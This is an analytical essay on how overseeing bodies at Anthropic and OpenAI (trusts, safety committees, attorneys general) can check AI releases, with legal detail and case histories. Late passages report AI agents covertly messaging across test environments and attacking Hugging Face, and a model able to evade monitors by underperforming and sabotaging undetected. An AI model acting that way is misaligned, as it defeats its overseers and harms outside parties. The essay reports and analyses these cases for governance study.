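An empty seat is the easiest problem to see from outside. A short vacancy means little, because a good search can take several months. But the LTBT has had at least one vacancy for nearly three years, and one of the board seats it fills was empty from May 2026 until at least October. loops urged the trustees to fill that seat quickly. Vacancies this long may mean that good candidates are turning the job down, or that the company objected to people the trustees wanted.

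Late notice is harder to spot, because outsiders rarely know when the overseeing body heard about a decision. The body could fix this by publishing, for each major release, the date the company's officers got the test results and the date the overseers got them. A gap of a day or two would be fine. If the overseers regularly got the results in the same week as the release, they would have time to read them but hardly any time to act.

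Management's summaries can be accurate and still omit the most important doubt. Overseers who rely on them may feel well informed because the slides are clear and the executives answer every question. A better sign that overseers are well informed is that they have read a full test report, talked with the people who ran the tests when no manager was present, and found at least one problem that nobody in management had mentioned.

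## Making the overseers answerable

An overseeing body also needs oversight. If trustees check the directors, someone has to check the trustees, and whoever does so could also be lazy or have a conflict of interest. Designers usually avoid adding more layers by leaving the last check to a court. But a court acts only when asked by someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

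Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors, and the company they run is one of the few parties that can sue the trustees. At OpenAI, final oversight rests with two state attorneys general, outside the organisation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, as calling the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The risk is greatest where nobody has legal standing to challenge the trustees.

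| Who acts | Their duty | To whom | Who can sue | What a court could order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's directors | Care and loyalty, and in a PBC a balance of interests | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, who need a minimum holding for claims about the balance | Stop or undo a decision; damages, mostly for disloyalty |
| A trust that controls the board | Not to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence when it uses its votes | The corporation and its other stockholders | Stockholders | Undo a vote or a deal; damages for disloyalty or bad faith |
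| The LTBT's trustees | To use their powers for the trust's purpose | The purpose, since there are no beneficiaries | The company, groups of long-standing stockholders and probably a fellow trustee | Order the trustees to act, or remove them |
| The OpenAI Foundation's directors | Care and loyalty to the charity's mission | The charity | The attorneys general, and in some states a fellow director | Order compliance, remove directors, recover the charity's money |

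### Directors elected by a trust

Directors owe no special duty to whoever elected them. Delaware's Court of Chancery held this in 1987, in *Phillips v. Insituform*, for directors elected by a special class of stock. If the trustees ask Reed Hastings to vote for a delay and he concludes that it would be wrong for the company, he has to vote against it. The trustees can remove him for that vote, but they can't sue him over it.

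Stockholders can sue directors on the corporation's behalf, and any money they win goes to the corporation. They normally have to first ask the board to bring the case, or show that too few directors could consider the request impartially.

A PBC's stockholders can also sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic's IPO therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. At the $83 offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. If the company had stayed private at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard said was expected, the plaintiffs would have needed roughly $30 billion of stock.

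OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so the 2% rule applies. OpenAI's lawyers valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion during the Musk trial, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. At that valuation, 2% of the company is worth about $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft easily meet the threshold, and hardly anyone else could.

Anthropic's trust owns too little stock to sue on its own over the public benefit it exists to protect. It owns one of the company's several billion shares and may not sell it, so it would first need to recruit an ordinary investor.

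Winning such a suit is harder than bringing one. Section 365 protects almost any informed balancing decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless a director had a conflict or the charter says otherwise. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from damages for carelessness, so a successful plaintiff would probably get a court order but no money. Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious face another obstacle, because Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit.

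Stockholders may have a better chance of suing directors for neglect than for how they balanced competing interests. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. The test is whether directors made an honest effort to monitor a central legal risk, and a charter can't excuse them if they didn't try. An AI company's directors would be exposed to such a claim if they never asked for safety results, but not if they read the results carefully and then approved a bad release.

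### Whether the trust is a controlling stockholder

Delaware law puts extra duties on a stockholder who controls a company, because a controller can use the board to enrich itself. In March 2025 the legislature rewrote section 144 of the corporation law and defined the term. A stockholder controls a company if it meets any of three tests:

- It has most of the votes in electing directors generally, or in electing directors who together hold a majority of the board's votes.
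- It has a right to put people of its own choosing into a majority of the seats.
- It has at least a third of the votes in those elections, together with managerial power equal to a majority owner's.

The LTBT seems to meet the first test, since its share carries every vote on four of the seven seats. The trustees' lawyers could argue that the trust chooses only three directors freely, because it reportedly needs the nominating committee's consent to fill the seventh seat. But that argument bears on the second test, which depends on who chooses the directors. The first test counts votes, so the trust probably still meets it if Class T formally elects all four directors. The Founder LLC, with 50.1% of the general votes, probably qualifies too, in which case Anthropic would have two controlling stockholders. Nasdaq's "controlled company" label doesn't settle these questions, because Nasdaq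 applies its own test. The OpenAI Foundation clearly controls OpenAI Group, since it appoints every director.

Being labeled a controller has modest consequences for a trust with no stake in the profits. Courts look hardest at deals that give the controller a benefit other stockholders don't share. The LTBT does receive money from Anthropic. If a stockholder challenged that spending, the company could defend it by showing that a committee of informed and disinterested directors had approved it. Under the amended section, a director doesn't count as interested merely because the controller elected her, so the directors the trust elected could approve the trust's budget. The OpenAI Foundation's free use of company staff and technology is a much larger benefit of the same kind.

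A controller also has duties when it votes. Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, removed two of its directors to stop a plan to liquidate the business. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to change a company's course must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. It found that Lampert had acted in good faith and had good enough reasons for removing the directors, although it ruled against him on a later buyout. The 2025 amendments abolished money damages for a controller's carelessness.

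Trustees who removed a director because they honestly feared a dangerous release would therefore have a strong defence if stockholders sued. But under this case law a controller breaches no duty by leaving its votes unused, so corporate law gives nobody a claim against trustees who fail to act. This is a problem because inaction is the trustees' most likely failure.

### Trustees and the directors of a charity

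Trust law covers inaction. A trustee who never considers whether to keep a director is neglecting their duty, however lenient the standard. But the company and its long-standing stockholders, who enforce the LTBT, are more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

A fellow trustee might also complain that the trustees are doing too little. Trustees ordinarily have to take reasonable steps to prevent one another's breaches, and can go to court to do so. A dissenting LTBT trustee would know what her colleagues had ignored, which no investor would. The trust agreement is worth checking for limits on this right, since Delaware now lets drafters reserve enforcement to particular people.

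A court could order the trustees to ask for test results or hold a vote, and could remove a trustee who refused. Damages would be a poor remedy. They can restore savings that a family's trustee has squandered, but the LTBT's share earns nothing, so the trust would lose no money even after years of neglect.

The directors of a charity answer mainly to the state attorney general, who can demand documents, ask a judge to remove directors and recover money they misused. The attorney general can move quickly when a charity is about to give up an asset, as Pennsylvania's did in 2002 when the trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the chocolate company. Usually, though, a few lawyers watch thousands of charities and learn about trouble from newspapers or from people who write to them. An election can also change how willing the office is to sue a large, popular local company.

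California lets a sitting director of a charity incorporated there sue over a breach, and the state's attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to bring a case under his supervision. The director's right to sue may not apply to the Foundation, which is a Delaware corporation. Members of the public generally cannot sue by either route.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable promises himself. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he co-founded the organisation and put $38 million into it in its first years. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached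 Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

Donors normally give up control of a gift when they make it, and they can't sue just because the charity later disappoints them. To establish his own right to sue, Musk argued that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust for the purpose he had given them for. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came without conditions and weren't specific enough to create a trust. Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

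The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He had filed the federal case in August 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. The verdict was only advisory because judges decide claims about breach of trust, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely.

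The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the verdict form shows jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Nobody can therefore fairly cite the case as approval of OpenAI's restructuring, or as a ruling that donors can't enforce a charity's promises.

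Musk announced an appeal at once but had not filed one by August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case's later stages. Other claims are still before the same judge, so he can't appeal yet unless she declares the first ruling final. He asked her to do so on 19 May, and she had not decided. The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and his own AI company, xAI, claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting investors and dealing exclusively with each other. OpenAI has brought counterclaims, which Musk and xAI denied on 10 August. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor to mediate the whole dispute. A settlement would leave the question about the charity permanently unanswered.

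University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance rules. One reason is the time limit for suing. A charity can change course in small steps, and a donor who waits until the change is unmistakable may find that the time limit began running years earlier. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, so he could still have sued over the 2019 changes when he negotiated the restructuring agreements.

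Musk's own interests are another reason. He wanted to break up the finances of a company that competes with his own, xAI, and every argument he made about the mission also served xAI. The arguments could still be right, but a settlement on his terms might have suited him better than the public. An attorney general at least has a duty to represent the charity's beneficiaries.

### A release due in ten days

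The practical differences between the two structures are clearest when time is short. Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days, its testers are uneasy, and the overseeing body objects.

Under OpenAI's own procedure, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can halt the release itself, without having to persuade or replace anyone. If a majority of its members agreed, they could do so the same day.

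The first risk is that the overseers don't find out in time. The committee's right to approve safety decisions comes from an unpublished contract, so it is unclear what happens if the committee doesn't respond. The company may have to wait for its approval before each release, or it may be free to release a model unless the committee vetoes it. OpenAI's procedure, in which the chief executive makes the decision, looks more like a veto arrangement.

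The other risk is that directors who serve only on the Foundation's board could be outvoted on the SSC. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is one such director. Another is Paul Christiano, one of the LTBT's first trustees, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is probably the second director from outside the Group's board whom the restructuring agreements required by 28 October. The three other SSC members named in 2024 sit on both boards, so they could outvote Kolter and Christiano even if Christiano joined the committee. The full Foundation board could also reduce the committee's authority, although it would have to tell California's attorney general first.

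If the company released the model over the SSC's objection, the Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors or sue over the contract. The attorney general could ask a San Francisco judge for an emergency order. Courts can issue such orders within a day or two, which might be soon enough to prevent a release but not to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's trustees have further to go.

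| Days | What the trustees do | Where it can stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | They learn of the release and ask for the test results | The charter's notice rule may not cover an ordinary release, and the company can withhold some material |
| 3–4 | They put their case to the directors they elected, who ask for a board meeting | The directors may disagree, or the meeting may come too late |
| 5 | The board votes on a delay | If the seventh seat is empty, three votes against three fail |
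| 6–8 | They remove a director who voted against the delay and elect another | They may have no candidate ready, and a stockholder may sue |
| 9–10 | The board votes again | The new director may need more time, or may agree with management |

Getting a meeting could take some of the ten days. The bylaws determine who can call one and how much notice directors must get. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board, according to the company's prospectus. Hastings is the lead independent director, who at many companies can call the independent directors together. Management might also argue that a release is its own decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the company to defer to the board on releases. The board can still take up the matter, but only if its members insist, because Delaware law puts it in charge of the whole business.

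Days six to eight are the weakest part of the plan. The trustees can sign the paper that removes a director in minutes, but it would be much harder to find someone qualified who will join the board of a $2 trillion company in the middle of a fight, accept the legal exposure and read several hundred pages by the weekend. One of the trust's own seats has already stood empty for a long time. The trustees could prepare by keeping two or three vetted candidates in reserve, though the reported consent rule would still slow them down if the director they wanted to replace held the seventh seat.

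A stockholder could meanwhile ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether the removal was valid. The court often limits a company to ordinary business until it has ruled on who the directors are. It is unclear whether releasing a frontier model counts as ordinary business. If it does, the officers could release the model before the court rules. If it doesn't, the lawsuit would give the trustees the delay they wanted.

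The route is shorter if the trust agreement contains the blocking power that Bilanz reported, which other accounts don't mention. Without that power, the trustees' best hope in ten days is that the directors they elected already agree with them, or that management prefers a short delay to a public quarrel.

If OpenAI's overseers did nothing, the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. If Anthropic's did nothing, the only possible plaintiffs would be the company itself, which wanted the release; its long-standing investors; and any trustee who had objected. Members of the public could not sue the overseers in either case. Someone the model later injured could sue the company for the harm, but that suit would not be about oversight.

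### What legal scholars make of these bodies

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School has long doubted that directors will serve the public just because they are free to. With Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, he studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity buyers under state laws that let directors weigh the interests of employees and communities. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) found that the directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but did very little for anyone else. The few protections for employees or communities were mostly cosmetic.

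In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a November 2026 interview about Anthropic's prospectus, Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. His earlier research suggests that someone must gain by keeping the commitment. Anthropic's directors receive much of their pay in stock. The trustees don't, but they also have no incentive to be brave. A trustee who prevents a disaster by delaying a model gets no thanks, because nobody sees the disaster that was avoided.

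The directors in those hundred sales owed their seats to shareholders, who were about to receive a large payment. The study didn't include bodies that shareholders can't elect or pay, and the members of such bodies might behave differently.

Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks the Long-Term Benefit Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only to a limited extent, according to Head Topics. In his example, Twitter's directors could have considered more than Musk's price if the company had been a public benefit corporation. But directors with more discretion still have to decide how to use it, and the pressure to take the money grows with the sum.

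Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the agreements protect OpenAI's mission better than the company's earlier proposals would have, but that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She adds that outsiders can barely judge how well such a company governs itself, because it has to publish so little.

Defenders of these structures answer that overseers are meant to be independent of shareholders. Anthropic's lawyers built the LTBT so that the people choosing most of the board would have no stake in the outcome. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued that a company depends on investments by employees, creditors and communities as well as shareholders, and that all of them do better if no one group controls the directors. On this view, a trust that no investor can dismiss has the independence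 that boards should have anyway.

Both sides may be partly right. Taking away the shareholders' leverage removes a strong incentive for trustees to act wrongly. Their only remaining incentives to act well are their conscience, their reputations and whatever outsiders can find out about them. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly such motives influence people when a delay costs billions, and legal analysis can't answer that.

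### Choosing among the remedies

Publication is the easiest way to strengthen those motives. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that a trust agreement could easily leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well. The agreement now appears to be public, so people can check its wording, and the next useful step would be to publish how the trustees use it. They could publish the dates on which they received test results and state after each major release whether they had objected and how the company had responded. OpenAI should start by publishing the SSC's contract. Publication wouldn't stop a release on day ten, and trustees who expect publicity may put less in writing. But it would let people see if trustees had been silent for three years, a failure that no plaintiff is likely to pursue.

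A named enforcer outside the company would close the gap in standing. Adding one to the LTBT now would be hard. Morley and colleagues explain that once the trust can elect a majority of the board, material changes to the trust need the consent of both the trustees and the stockholders, or of a supermajority of stockholders alone. In practice the founders would have to agree. The Musk case also shows why the choice of enforcer matters, because one with a rival business or a fixed cause could tie the trustees up in litigation. A sensible clause would exclude anyone with money from a competitor. It would let the enforcer sue over missed duties, such as never asking for test results, but not over the trustees' judgments about a particular model.

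Outside review helps most if it starts early. The trustees can already ask for an independent review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but a reviewer who first sees a model ten days before its release will have barely started when the model comes out. Embedded evaluators who can speak directly to the trustees could answer the trustees' questions within days.

Longer fixed terms would protect idle trustees as well as troublesome ones, so they make sense only if someone with standing is willing to ask a court to remove a trustee for neglect.

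None of these would help much in the ten-day case, where the trustees' real difficulty is lack of time. A power to postpone a release once, for perhaps 30 days, would give them time to get an expert opinion, talk to the directors and, if necessary, replace one. The board would still make the final decision, so the trustees wouldn't be running the company. Anthropic could grant the power in its charter, or by contract under the 2024 law that lets a Delaware corporation limit its own actions. A month's delay would cost the company a lot of money and might give a competitor the lead, and trustees who used the power for trivial reasons would deserve to lose it. They would also have to explain each postponement, because stockholders would notice it, unlike a decision to do nothing.

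## How the overseeing bodies at AI companies have used their powers

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, and within five days it had to agree to take him back. No overseeing body at an AI company has challenged management as openly since. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed some of the company's releases, but in private. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has elected four of the company's directors and has not publicly opposed anything the company did.

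### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business, and a simple majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, so six remained. Three of them worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, didn't work for the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

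On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day.

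Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. Murati soon sided with them, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Dario Amodei rejected a proposed merger with Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). A few hours after Shear's appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company.

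On Monday, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, already supplied OpenAI's computing, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the staff had gone, the directors would still have had legal control of OpenAI, but with hardly anyone left to run it.

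Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, a position it gave up in July 2024.

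The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had not removed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman then rejoined the board.

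OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The two directors who supervised the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The summary is therefore better evidence of how the old board acted than of whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the board could do little with its formal power without the support of staff and investors. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a prolonged fight would have put that sale at risk. The staff could make the directors' authority useless by leaving, without anyone having to prove in court that the directors lacked it. Toner and McCauley later drew a similar lesson, arguing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance at AI companies can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit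 incentives and that governments need to regulate.

The rival explanation is that the directors communicated their reasons badly and were largely unprepared for what followed. Bloomberg reported that even Shear, whom they had just appointed, didn't plan to stay unless they gave him their reasons in writing. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors. He also said that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

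Toner defended the secrecy in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors believed that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan. She also gave details that the original announcement had lacked, saying that Altman hadn't told the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, hadn't disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

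The directors consulted so few people beforehand because they needed secrecy. That reason no longer applied over the weekend, when Altman already knew, but they still said little, perhaps partly because they feared a lawsuit.

I think better preparation would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Toner's examples might have won over some employees if staff had heard them on the Friday, especially if Murati and Sutskever had vouched for them. But Microsoft's offer and the threat to the share sale would have been just as strong. And if WilmerHale was right that safety concerns didn't cause the dismissal, the episode doesn't show what staff would do if a board stopped a release that their own safety testers thought was dangerous. Some might well side with the board.

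Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if they replaced directors to delay a model, because its employees also own a lot of stock. The trustees would need a specific public explanation ready on the first day and new directors who had already agreed to stay through a revolt.

### The SSC's record

OpenAI's new board announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*). At first the committee was purely advisory, with 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive sat on the committee meant to examine his own company's safety decisions.

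In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. Sam Altman left the committee, which gained the authority to delay a release. OpenAI also reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which the company had begun releasing a few days earlier.

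The best public evidence of how the committee has used its authority is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

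So the SSC has done more than receive briefings. Kolter's mention of a final review also suggests that the company normally brings important models to the committee before release, although it doesn't show that the committee's unpublished contract requires this. But he was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. The committee's authority has not yet been tested as the old board's was in 2023, when the board failed to uphold a decision that the company strongly opposed.

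The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the question of whether the committee hears about problems early enough. Not For Private Gain's chronology shows several points at which OpenAI could have stopped the agents:

- In May, a team noticed that agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages. It didn't understand how serious this was.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
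- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.
- After the attack itself, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The SSC's authority covers model development, so it could probably have ordered a halt to the evaluation in June if it had known. Nobody has disclosed whether it knew. Its documented role begins afterwards, with the review of the incident. OpenAI (2026) announced that outside advisers were helping with this review, "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It also said it would go over the results with the committee and with the internal Safety Advisory Group.

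### Who made OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In the months after the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, released GPT-6 Astra with limits, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The available evidence suggests that management made these decisions, though the SSC could have made any of them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The announcement attributes all of this to "we" and does not mention any committee or director.

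OpenAI slowed work on Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. The policy required the slowdown until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management decides on safeguards and the SSC oversees those decisions, so management decides whether to pause unless the committee intervenes. Employees can also stop individual training runs and tests. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

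The release of Astra is harder to attribute to a particular body. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, again uses "we" for the company, which judged its safeguards sufficient for release and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Neither that document nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, names a committee.

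That overview discloses a problem that an overseeing body should have considered carefully. Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Based on Kolter's testimony, the SSC probably reviewed the model before release, but neither statement confirms this or shows whether the limits on cyber work were the committee's idea.

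At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained it publicly, saying that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, but someone else may have made the decision. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which quotes her statement to CNBC, also mentions another temporary halt to training that week, without naming who ordered it.

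Most likely, management made these decisions and the SSC reviewed at least the release of Astra. A committee has no reason to overrule managers who stop on their own, so the SSC's apparent absence is only weak evidence against it. But OpenAI stopped after a public disaster, when caution was easier to justify. Stopping the evaluation in June, before the attack, would have been better evidence that internal oversight worked.

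### Whether OpenAI has kept its commitments

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment examined 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Although the campaign had opposed the restructuring, the assessment found no definite breach.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
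| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors; the SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC has a contractual right of approval; its chair can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions put the mission first; the Foundation gets the staff it needs; most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent |
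| Uncertain | 1 | OpenAI Group has the required board committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board; OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on its mission |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody outside the company has seen a sign of a breach. For example, OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) still has its right of approval.

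The first potential breach is of the rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face attack casts doubt on whether the company is following this rule, because the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. I don't find this very persuasive, because the rule covers directors' reasons, and the known mistakes look more like carelessness by staff than a choice by directors to put money first.

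The complaint about resources is stronger. The SSC's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation is entitled to staff from the company, so its directors are more to blame than the company if they never asked for any.

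Altman is the only director of OpenAI Group who also works in its management. But Not For Private Gain counts six of the Foundation's ten directors in September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer of OpenAI. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. The agreements let OpenAI Group's own board decide whether such ties affect a director's independence, so OpenAI Group may be complying with the wording even though most of its directors have some business reason to want OpenAI to do well.

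The assessment also criticizes how OpenAI has handled its safety policy. The Preparedness Framework called for an update before any model reached the critical level, because it didn't yet specify safeguards for such a model. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September without first updating the framework, so it was working out the safeguards as it went along. The SSC had the power to insist on the update before the release.

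In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. It is narrower than the older policy and leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million per violation of the new framework, but the SSC is one of the few bodies that can hold OpenAI to the parts that appear only in the older policy.

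The assessment doesn't include a response from OpenAI or from either attorney general. The two offices can raise the assessment's concerns at their regular meetings with OpenAI, but nothing about those meetings is public. The company's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, was a chance to respond. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to disclose when the SSC had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board later in September, which has probably closed one gap since the assessment.

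### The directors the LTBT elected

The LTBT has elected four directors, all of whom had held senior jobs in large companies.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
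| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official | February 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |

When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it wrote that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the seven-member board. That is possible only if the trust also chose Liddell.

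The trust was slow to use its seats. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, when Kreps was the only director it had elected, and it reached a majority about 17 months later. Part of the delay may not have been the trustees' fault. After Hastings joined, stockholders had elected three of the board's five members, so the trust could take another seat only if one of those three left or the board grew, which it eventually did, to seven. But the trust was also short of members for most of this period, and three or four part-time trustees may have taken a long time to find directors.

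The majority lasted less than two months before Kreps resigned. As loops noted, the trust still hadn't replaced him in October, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

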